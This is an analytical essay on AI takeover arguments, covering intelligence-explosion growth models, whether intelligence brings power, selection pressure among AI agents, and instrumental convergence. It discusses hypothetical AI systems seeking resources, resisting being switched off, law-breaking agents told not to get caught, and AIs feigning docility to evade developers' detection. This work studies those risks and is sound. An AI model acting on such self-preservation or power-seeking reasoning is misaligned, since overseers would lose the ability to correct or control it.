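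These studies compare language models with each other, and language models have similar designs and training. Chilson and Schwitzgebel focus more on comparing machines with people. They argue that AI has "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with failures that few humans would share, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. Any overall score would depend on how one weighted the tasks, as with Legg and Hutter's formula. They also warn against concluding from a single silly mistake that an AI lacks general intelligence, since nobody concludes this about humans because they fall for optical illusions.

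If they are right, there may be no definite moment at which AI reaches "human level". This is less of a problem for the explosion argument, which requires only that machines be good at AI research. But AI research is itself a mixture of tasks. A system could be superhuman at writing code but poor at deciding which experiments are worth running, and people would then have to make those decisions at human speed.

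### What the numbers on the scale mean

Even a perfect ranking would not show how much more intelligent one system is than another. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example of two people who score six and four out of ten on a mathematics test. The first is not 50% better at mathematics than the second. The Epoch index and IQ share this limitation. Going from an IQ of 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100, because the spacing depends on the assumptions of whoever built the scale. Epoch AI calls an index value an abstract number and converts it into expected benchmark scores to give it a meaning.

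In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord uses chess to explain how this affects claims about growth. Ignoring draws, a player whose Elo rating is $d$ points higher than their opponent's has odds of $10^{d/400}$ to 1 of winning, so every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

| Lead over a fixed opponent | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
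|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 points | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 points | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 points | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Suppose a chess program gains 400 rating points every ten years. Over the same games against a fixed opponent, its rating grows linearly, its odds of winning grow exponentially, and its chance of winning hardly changes after the first decade or two.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad cites a survey in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. He infers that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. But the same gains are exponential when measured as odds of winning, which weakens this argument.

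Thorstad's argument is stronger when he turns the problem against defenders of the explosion. The number of transistors in the best computer chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which sounds absurd. Anyone who predicts machines a thousand times more intelligent than humans should explain what that means and why such machines would be so much more powerful.

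Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord imagines measuring a system by the average time it works before making a mistake. If its success rate rises to 100%, that time becomes infinite, but the system has only stopped making mistakes at one kind of task. He thinks the "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, is somewhat similar. It measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and even an infinite time horizon would not prove that a system was as creative as a person or learned as efficiently.

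One way to avoid the problem is to measure progress in time. If researchers with AI systems achieve in one year what people alone would have achieved in ten, progress is ten times faster, whichever scale of intelligence is used.

### The growth equation

The usual mathematical model of an explosion is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

where $A$ is the capability of AI on some scale and $dA/dt$ is the rate at which it grows. The constant $k$ sets the overall speed, and $r$ determines how strongly capability feeds back into growth. If $A$ doubles, growth becomes $2^r$ times as fast.

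The effect of $r$ is easiest to see in the time each doubling takes. The time to go from $A$ to $2A$ is proportional to $A^{1-r}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. The table shows the length of four doublings, in months, when the first takes a year.

| $r$ | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | Linear |
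| 1/2 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 | Quadratic |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | Exponential |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | Hyperbolic |

When $r$ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even if capability gains more each year than it did the year before. When $r$ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When $r$ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve goes to infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. In the last row, this happens after 24 months. Thorstad reports that in a model of this kind from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this literally. If a model has a singularity, something it leaves out must limit growth before that date.

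To estimate $r$, recent writers borrow an equation from the economist Charles Jones, who used it to describe technological progress:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

$L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is its productivity. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent $\beta$ accounts for good ideas becoming harder to find as technology advances.

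In Jones's original setting, the researchers are people. Now suppose that AI systems do the research, and let $A$ stand for the amount of research they get done per unit of computing power. With a total computing power of $C$, the amount of research labour is $L = CA$. If $C$ stays constant, substituting this into Jones's equation gives the simple growth equation again, with

$$r = 1 + \lambda - \beta.$$

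Growth therefore leads to a singularity if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, meaning that the extra labour from each improvement more than makes up for the greater difficulty of the next one. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.4, then $r$ is 1.2 and capability explodes. If $\beta$ is 0.8 instead, $r$ is 0.8 and each doubling takes longer than the last.

Ord remarks that this is really a model of an explosion in efficiency, not intelligence, because $A$ measures how efficiently AI systems of a fixed ability can work. A laboratory could have billions of copies of a mediocre researcher and still lack the ideas of a brilliant one. He thinks the model may give a lower limit on what could happen, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, but he says a model of intelligence itself is still missing.

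Growth in intelligence might be much slower. In a post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, the writer considers the case where designing machines has the same diminishing returns as chess. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its logarithm, then after a time $T$ it has grown roughly like $T \log T$, barely faster than linear. The writer finds this very plausible but says nobody can know for sure.

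### Generation time

The growth equation assumes that capability rises smoothly. In practice, it rises in steps, because engineers have to design and train each model before it can help with the next one. The generation time is the time from one system to its improved successor. Ord shows that a singularity depends much more on generation time than on the size of the improvements.

Suppose that every round takes six months. In ten years there are 20 rounds, and 20 finite improvements can't add up to infinity, even if each of them squares the system's capability. For capability to become infinite by a certain date, there must be infinitely many rounds before that date. If $T_n$ is the length of the $n$th round, the total

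$$T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + \dots$$

must be finite. The improvements must also add up to more than any limit, but they don't have to get any larger.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case like this in 1985. AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and they run on those computers themselves. If they take two years to double the speed of computers, they then work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on. The total is

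$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4,$$

so computers would become infinitely fast within four years.

Rounds of improvement could keep getting shorter without ever producing a singularity, however large each improvement was. If they lasted 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time would still grow without limit, because the third and fourth rounds together last more than half a year, as do the next four, the next eight and so on.

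Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can be brought arbitrarily close to zero. New chip manufacturing technology can take decades to develop, and better training methods can take months. An AI system can rewrite some of the software around it in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes the system capable, so he expects this kind of improvement to run out quickly.

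Growth can still be alarming without a singularity. If no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month, the first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. Computers never become infinitely fast, but after the first four years they become 4,096 times faster every year.

Ord finds it quite plausible that capability would broadly follow a curve that starts with exponential growth at the pace of human research. Growth would then accelerate as AI systems do more of the work and the rounds of improvement get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth would be exponential again, at a much higher rate, until it approaches a ceiling.

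Generation time also matters in the philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 version of the argument. Chalmers proposes that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system is 10% more intelligent than the last, 73 rounds are enough for a thousandfold increase. This takes 146 years at two years a round, and about 17 months at a week a round. Both fit his premise, but only the second looks like an explosion.

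### Whether the growth would last

Chalmers supports his premise with the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns would stay high through many rounds of recursive self-improvement. He adds that Turing was unusually good at designing machines in particular, and that many people who were more intelligent could not have done the same.

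Both objections seem right. Chalmers is willing to talk about the ability to design AI systems instead of intelligence, which avoids the second. But he then needs evidence that this ability keeps growing in proportion, and one man's career provides very little.

In his book, Bostrom treats the growth of intelligence as the amount of skilled design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each further improvement takes. He expects recalcitrance to be low partly because developers could quickly improve a system by giving it more to read, such as the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad agrees that this would help but sees no reason to think such gains would continue long enough to produce a superintelligence.

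Thorstad's own case starts from the claim that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, only by spending far more on research, and the productivity of that research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because it comes from the problems rather than from the people working on them.

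This is a good reason not to project past progress into the future, but it doesn't rule out an explosion. In the growth model, $\beta$ represents ideas becoming harder to find, and the model still explodes if research labour grows fast enough to compensate. Thorstad's example of Moore's law shows how this could happen. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. To keep this up, chipmakers had to increase their research effort by a factor of about 18. If machines had done the research, and their effort had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, it would have increased about three-million-fold. This comparison favours the explosion argument, since faster chips don't automatically make better researchers, and chipmakers also need factories, materials and energy.

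In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) makes a similar case about science in general, claiming that it progresses linearly even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. In his view, physics may have advanced slightly less between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. To explain this, he simulated a scientific field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of resources. Researchers took turns choosing the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that their resources allowed. On average, the first researcher contributed 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concludes that discoveries become exponentially harder, and that a self-improving AI would stagnate unless it received exponentially more computing power.

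The simulation is too simple to show this. In an exponential decline, each researcher would achieve the same fraction of the previous one's total, but here the second achieves 39% of the first researcher's total and the third achieves 79% of the second's. More seriously, Chollet assumes a limited supply of discoveries, which guarantees that progress will eventually run out. He acknowledges that an AI's progress could look exponential at first if the supply of big discoveries is large enough. The disagreement is then about how much remains to be discovered about AI, and Chollet has no more data on that than Good had when he guessed that there is no ceiling.

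In his MIRI reply to Chollet's later essay, Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear. He blames human institutions and the need for every new person to learn everything from the beginning. Machines could copy knowledge from one to another, which would remove one cause of slow progress but would not make the remaining discoveries any easier.

In the same essay Chollet argues that when one part of a system improves, the other parts limit the gain. Speeding up a factory's conveyor belt doesn't by itself raise output. Conquered land helps armies conquer more, and investors reinvest their profits, but he thinks such processes end up growing linearly or levelling off. Yudkowsky answers that the world economy has grown exponentially because people find ways around bottlenecks. This example refutes the claim that self-reinforcing growth can't be exponential, but it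 is weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion because the economy takes decades to double.

Yudkowsky also expects bottlenecks to limit how much AI research could speed up. He guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster, and that if their computers were 1,000 times faster instead, progress would be at most five times faster.

Thorstad borrows a simple calculation from economists who study AI and growth. If AI makes a fraction $p$ of a process instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes

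$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

times as fast. With nine-tenths of the process automated, this is 10. With 99% automated, it is 100. A single slow step can therefore put a limit on the whole process, and Thorstad doubts that developers could speed up mining, building factories and generating power as much as they could speed up software.

Other limits come from physics. The transistors in the best chips are already only about ten atoms wide. Ord adds that progress could stop because a particular kind of chip or algorithm can't be improved further, or because there is no training data for some skills. An explosion could therefore end far below the highest intelligence that physics allows. People who imagine that it would produce an all-knowing, perfectly rational machine are assuming that none of these limits would stop it first.

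Thorstad also notes that projections of rapid growth can fail badly. A 1960 model implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. The population has grown more slowly than the model predicted, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

His case is strong against a singularity, and against growth that continues until machines are thousands of times more intelligent than people, but much weaker against a few years of very fast progress. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, a decade's worth of progress would arrive every year. The growth curve would have the same shape as before, but society would have a tenth of the time to prepare for each new capability.

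### Signs of feedback in AI research

AI systems already contribute to AI research. Ord's examples include systems that found better methods of training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write the code for new AI systems and ran experiments to improve them.

AI is doing a growing share of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI, but that doesn't necessarily make the research much faster. By the formula above, if AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only a third faster. If AI did half the work instantly, research would go twice as fast. The biggest effect comes at the end, when AI takes over the last tasks that people still do. A company could see modest effects for a long time and then a sudden acceleration, or the last few tasks could prove too hard to automate and the acceleration would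 never come.

Even a large speed-up would not show that $r$ is above 1, which requires each improvement to speed up research by more than the next improvement increases in difficulty. Ord warns that researchers can't settle this by watching growth for a limited time. Suppose capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points. Growth would get faster forever without reaching a singularity, though the first few months might look like the approach to one. Measurements of AI capability are also noisy, and when $r$ is close to 1, a small error is enough to change the conclusion from an explosion to a slowdown, or the reverse.

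Ord also doubts that success in one area would carry over to all the others. Much recent progress has come from training models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems. He thinks performance may level off on tasks without such a check, even with unlimited computing power.

He suggests that regulators could require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. Generation time is measured in days and months, whereas intelligence has no scale that everyone accepts.

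## Whether dominance comes from intelligence or from evolution

Machines far more intelligent than people would take over only if they were able to take control and tried to. Writers on both sides often treat these two conditions as one. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has repeatedly pointed out that the most intelligent people don't rule the world. This could mean that intelligence brings little power, in which case a superintelligent machine would be fairly harmless whatever its goals. It could also mean that intelligent people seldom want power, in which case the machine would be harmless only as long as nothing gave it a reason to seek control.

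### The ability to dominate

CoinGeek's *Fear of AI becoming threat to humanity is preposterous* quotes an interview in which LeCun said that if the smartest humans wanted to dominate others, Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful, but they were neither. The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter* reports a social media post in which he made the same point, saying that the smartest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss.

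The usual answer is to compare species instead of people. Humans are not especially strong or fast, yet they and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich attribute this to intelligence, particularly collective intelligence. They also cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans could keep their independence among machines much more intelligent than they are. Gorillas and humans had a common ancestor about 10 million years ago, and the survival of gorillas now depends on human decisions. The same is true of chimpanzees, which are even closer relatives of humans.

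Both observations can be true, because a cause can matter a great deal between groups and hardly show within one. Suppose that a creature's power is the sum of its intelligence and everything else that helps, such as luck, charm and connections, and that the two are independent. If intelligence has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $\sigma_I$ and everything else has one of $\sigma_E$, the correlation between intelligence and power is

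$$r = \frac{\sigma_I}{\sqrt{\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_E^2}}.$$

Suppose $\sigma_I$ is 10 and $\sigma_E$ is 5 across many different kinds of mind. The correlation is 0.89, so intelligence nearly determines who has power. Among humans, whose brains are very similar, suppose $\sigma_I is only 1 and $\sigma_E$ is still 5. The correlation falls to 0.20, although each unit of intelligence adds as much power as before. This is the statistical version of Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet that Einstein's brain was nearly the same as everyone else's.

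The numbers are invented. They show only that LeCun's observation doesn't refute the gorilla problem, not how much power a machine would gain from intelligence beyond the human range. Humans have language and apes don't, for instance, but a machine can't gain that advantage over people, who already have language. The forum essay *The Power of Intelligence* questions the common assumption that a superintelligence would have practically unlimited power.

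Human experience can also mislead in the opposite direction. A brilliant physicist can usually hold a conversation, keep a secret and judge whether someone is lying. A machine with the uneven abilities that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes could be far better than Einstein at physics and still be unable to run a small office.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the argument builds power into its definition of intelligence. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) writes that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. This objection works against the loose definition people use in conversation, but less well against the careful ones. By Yudkowsky's definition, achieving a result with fewer resources shows more intelligence, and Stalin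 had the resources of an entire state.

Patel is more convincing about where power comes from. He thinks games like Go and Diplomacy mislead people about this because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning. In the real world, power mostly comes from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he leads as legitimate. Developers are mainly making AI systems better at economically valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel doubts that skill at these has much to do with power. He does not deny that an AI could seek power, or that someone could build one with a politician's skills.

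In their 2025 essay on AI as "normal technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call "intelligence" and "superintelligence" slippery concepts. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they replace these concepts with capability and power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Technology has made humans much more powerful without improving their brains, and they expect AI to do the same. They therefore compare AI with people who use AI, not with people working alone. In their view, people and organisations would keep control, and controlling AI would become a growing part of most jobs.

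Narayanan doubts that there is much room above human ability in most kinds of work. His slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes tasks where computation limits people, such as chess, from tasks where the limit is intrinsic, such as writing, or comes from missing knowledge, such as medical research. A faster computer will play better chess, but it can't calculate the result of a drug trial that nobody has run. He argues that most tasks aren't like chess. If gaining power over people isn't like chess either, a machine can't gain that power through greater intelligence alone.

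Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that bear directly on takeover. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forum post *AI is not normal technology* disputes both predictions. Another post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, raises what seems a more serious problem. Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. A chief executive who always follows the AI's advice still has the authority, but much of the power has moved to the AI, or to whoever controls it. Distinguishing capability from power is useful because a defender of step 3 must then explain how a machine gets from one to the other. But one obvious route is that people hand over decisions to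 save time and money.

LeCun's example is even weaker when we consider groups rather than individuals. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does. Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, although having many people like him helped Britain acquire an empire. The comparison between countries is weak evidence, since rich countries also have better schools and healthier children, which raise test scores. But much of what intelligent people produce plausibly benefits the groups they belong to.

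Patel concludes that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, and that no single AI will outthink the world. A reader replies in a comment below the essay that thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI could share a goal and combine talents that usually belong to different people, such as a physicist's knowledge and a politician's feel for others. A company with enough computers can run as many copies of its best model as it likes, whereas there was only one Einstein, and he had to persuade other people to do what he could not do himself.

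### The wish to dominate

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador set out the evolutionary argument most fully in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They argue that intelligence would not make a computer want to survive by any means, including subduing the human race, as it does in science fiction. They think people find the fictional version natural because of their own ancestry. Among primates, which were often violent, intelligence helped individuals gain rank and rank helped them reproduce, so intelligence and dominance came to seem inseparable.

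But they argue that intelligence is an adaptation like horns or claws. Horns are useful for fighting, but having horns doesn't make an animal want to fight. Likewise, intelligence helps achieve goals but doesn't supply them. Natural selection gave living things their goals, as instincts to survive and reproduce that lie deep in the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they didn't need a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

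LeCun and Zador cite other intelligent animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone. The males sometimes fight over females, but the females don't seek dominance. LeCun and Zador conclude that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

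The elephants are a good example because males and females of the same species presumably differ little in intelligence, yet they compete very differently. Intelligence alone is therefore not enough to produce a dominance drive. It isn't necessary either, since LeCun has pointed out elsewhere that wolves have a similar drive. But because every animal in the comparison evolved, the examples can't show how a mind that didn't evolve will behave.

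Many defenders of the takeover argument would accept most of this. The claim that intelligence doesn't determine a system's goals is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. But LeCun and Zador also infer that a machine will have the goals people give it, which requires a further premise about how well engineers can control what they build. The Internet Governance Project makes the same assumption in its reply to the physicist Max Tegmark, who warned that people may soon share the planet with minds that care less about them than humans cared about mammoths. It says that anyone who thinks AI cares about anything except what people tell it to care about doesn't understand the technology.

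The word "dominance" has two senses in this debate. A dominance drive concerns rank within a group, whereas humans dominate other species by deciding what happens to them. In his 2024 interview with TIME, LeCun used the first sense when he said that orangutans have no drive to dominate because it would be useless to a solitary animal. The interviewer switched to the second, replying that this is why humans are the dominant species and orangutans are not. Early hunters didn't kill the mammoths Tegmark mentions to gain rank over them, and people who clear a forest for palm oil usually have nothing against the orangutans in it. LeCun may well be right that machines will lack a dominance drive, but humans could still end up in the position of the orangutans.

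LeCun's article with Zador has a related weakness. It treats the will to survive and the will to dominate as if they came together, even though it says that the simplest organisms have survival instincts and that female elephants get by without a hierarchy. A machine might lack both instincts and still have a reason to stay switched on, as Omohundro's chess robot does. Russell raised this objection with LeCun in a public exchange the same year. It applies equally to Steven Pinker's version of the argument.

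Some writers also object to picturing an AI system as an individual. According to *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*, intelligence is a resource for solving problems, and people who imagine it as an entity are confusing machines with humans. A program that solves equations, for example, has no personal ambitions. This describes many AI systems well, but it fits agents less well, because companies build them to pursue a task over a long period and make their own decisions along the way.

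LeCun has given several other reasons for confidence. In a 2016 Facebook post, he wrote that to take over the world, an AI would have to be "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable". Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, answered that he didn't know anyone worried about malevolence, and that the concern was machines that harm people incidentally while pursuing something else. In the TIME interview, LeCun said that building a wish to dominate into an AI would be stupid, and that nobody would buy the result.

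The point about buyers is reasonable for a household assistant but less convincing for an army, or for a company that wants its AI to beat competitors. LeCun and Zador themselves imagine a third world war fought by superintelligent robots, though they expect the robots to stay under human command. When TIME asked what would happen if a person with an urge to dominate built that urge into an AI, LeCun replied that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", with the better-behaved systems acting as a kind of police. In a 2016 post that he labelled as not really serious, he had proposed a specialised AI whose only purpose would be to destroy a malevolent one. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, and that nobody would have one in a world of freely available AI. LeCun answered that many Americans own guns despite the police, but this doesn't establish that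 the good AI would win.

### Selection among AI systems

LeCun and Zador's conclusion depends on AI systems never undergoing natural selection. In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that they will. Selection doesn't require genes or living bodies. Hendrycks uses conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

- Individuals differ from one another.
- Offspring tend to resemble their parents.
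- Some variants leave more offspring than others.

AI systems meet all of these conditions. Models differ, developers base new ones on old ones, and the successful designs spread. Since natural selection tends to favour selfish creatures, Hendrycks expects it to favour selfish machines. He imagines a company that tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a less responsible competitor tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes make more money, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps a system spread at the expense of others, even if the system has no selfish intention. He is therefore predicting something closer to power-seeking than to greed.

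Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they object that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. But breeders have often favoured meek and obedient dogs, and have killed aggressive ones or kept them from reproducing. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks starts with this broad meaning of natural selection and then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing.

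They suggest thinking of AI as a domesticated species. Biologists usually call a species domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Today's AI systems clearly meet this test, while house cats barely do, because most cats choose their own mates. People decided to build and release GPT-5. It didn't arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. AI development also differs from ordinary biological evolution because companies borrow ideas from competitors, which tangles the family tree, and because engineers can redesign a system from scratch instead of waiting for small changes to accumulate.

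Domesticated animals and AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the outcome depends on what the breeders want.

It also depends on whether the breeders can recognise what they don't want. Suppose that 1% of AI agents are self-serving, and that because these agents are more profitable, companies make 10% more copies of them in each generation. Suppose also that developers detect and discard a fraction $d$ of the self-serving agents before copying the rest. The ratio of self-serving agents to others is then multiplied in every generation by

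$$1.1 \times (1-d).$$

| Self-serving agents that developers catch each generation | Share of self-serving agents after 50 generations |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 20% | Less than 0.01% |

The self-serving agents die out only if developers catch more than one in eleven of them, or about 9%; below that threshold, they spread. In this example domestication succeeds even with fairly poor detection, because the agents' advantage is small. If self-serving agents were twice as profitable as the others, developers would have to catch more than half of them.

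Boudry and Friederich consider whether an AI with "situational awareness", meaning that it understands what it is and how people select it, might pretend to be docile to avoid detection. They reply that this threatens to make the argument circular, since an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish. But selection always works on traits that some individuals already have, as the 1% in the example do, so the circularity is not a serious problem for Hendrycks. Boudry and Friederich's better reply is that, for selection to produce selfish AI, agents would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers ever managing to correct the trend. At one generation a year, the 50 generations in the table would take 50 years. If recursive self-improvement shortened each generation to a week, they would take less than a year.

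Hendrycks expects competition to make developers careless. Boudry and Friederich respond that competition helped make aviation safer. Airlines advertise their safety records, and an airline that neglects safety may not survive. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although early critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

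Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate. A nuclear reactor can fail in a limited number of ways, which engineers can study in advance, while a general-purpose AI could cause harm in ways nobody has thought of. Developers also understand little of what goes on inside their models. Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, though they occasionally had accidents, such as producing poisonous potatoes.

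Aviation is also a favourable comparison for a reason they don't discuss. A plane crash is impossible to miss and kills the airline's own customers. In Hendrycks's example, the company that uses the law-breaking agent makes more money while other people bear the cost, and the agent spreads because nobody notices. Market pressure would eliminate AI systems that harm their buyers but could favour ones that harm everyone else on their buyers' behalf.

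Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing power and money, they would have "gone feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed in the wild. Blind selection could then produce machines that struggle to survive and resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich take an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagines a walled park where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners manufacture their offspring. People could set up such a contest on purpose, or AI systems could escape by accident.

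An intelligence explosion would probably differ from this park, because machines that design their own successors would choose what to keep. Boudry and Friederich see no reason why a superintelligence would leave its own development to blind trial and error. This makes a slow drift toward selfishness less likely, but it offers no protection if the first machines already have harmful goals, since they would design the machines that follow.

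### What machines learn from human writing

A machine could also acquire something like human drives without selection, by learning from people whose drives evolved. Language models learn by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. To predict how a jealous courtier or an ambitious general will behave in the next chapter, a model has to learn a good deal about jealousy and ambition. LeCun and Zador's article doesn't address the possibility that a machine could pick up drives this way. Even if they are right that testosterone lies behind much of the struggle for rank, a language model, which has none, is still trained on many accounts of what people do under its influence.

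Learning from human writing is a weaker form of inheritance than the brain copying that Bostrom discussed. A copied brain would contain whatever mechanism produces ambition in the original, whereas a language model learns only from what people have written, and it learns just as much about people who are not ambitious. Human writing records wars, coups and office politics, but also treaties, apologies and patient answers to strangers' questions. The training data alone doesn't show whether a model will want to dominate anyone.

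Being able to describe a drive is also different from having it. A novelist can write a convincing tyrant without becoming one, and a model can complete a tyrant's speech without having a drive for power. This difference is less reassuring when the model is an agent with access to bank accounts and computer systems. If it acts as an ambitious person would, it can harm people even if it is only imitating ambition.

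After a language model's first stage of training, developers train it further, or fine-tune it, to behave like a helpful assistant and not like the other characters it could imitate. LeCun doesn't regard this as good enough. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design" rather than through fine-tuning. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he expects future systems to pursue explicit objectives within built-in guardrails, and that he compares the remaining risk to that of flying. His assurance that people will set the machines' goals therefore applies best to the kind of AI he hopes to see built. For language models, the lack of an evolutionary past is much weaker evidence that they won't seek dominance, so researchers have to test how each model behaves.

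## Seeking power without greed

Step 4 of the takeover argument is that a powerful system seeks resources whatever its final goal. This step rests on the instrumental convergence thesis and doesn't depend on machines having evolved drives. Many critics accept that power would be useful to a machine with almost any goal, but doubt that the machine would therefore pursue power, or pursue it far enough to threaten anyone.

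### The coffee robot

The standard example, from Stuart Russell, is a robot that is told to fetch coffee and can't do so if it is destroyed first. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, uses this example to answer the objection about greed. In its version, the robot has to cross a street on the way, and it won't drive in front of a truck, although nobody gave it a fear of death. Humans have a survival instinct that keeps them alive while they pursue other goals, but a robot can protect itself by planning.

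They make the same argument about resources. In their view, the danger comes from acquiring them, whatever the motive. A chess program can easily beat a human opponent without feeling competitive.

The motive still affects how much a machine would take. A greedy machine would seek more resources even if they were of no use to it, while one that sought them only as a means would stop once acquiring more hindered its goal more than it helped. For the same reason, Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drives", which suggests an inner urge that willpower sometimes resists. A robot that avoids trucks only because of its plan will stop avoiding them if the plan changes.

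Bostrom lists five things that would help with most final goals: survival, keeping the same goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He allows exceptions to all of them. A program that can copy itself exactly has little reason to protect any one copy. Intelligence is worth having only if it pays for itself. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. (Bostrom says that one can sometimes observe something similar in academics who get tenure.)

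Bostrom is least willing to make exceptions for resources. He argues that even a superintelligence without competitors could use more computing power than it needs to run its own mind, because the extra would let it think faster, make backups and build defences. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use material from elsewhere to protect the planet and to calculate how best to run it. Once it could build spacecraft that copy themselves, it would need to supply the resources for only one successful launch, so even a small benefit could justify expanding through much of the observable universe. This argument depends heavily on expansion requiring few resources.

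### The 2019 debate

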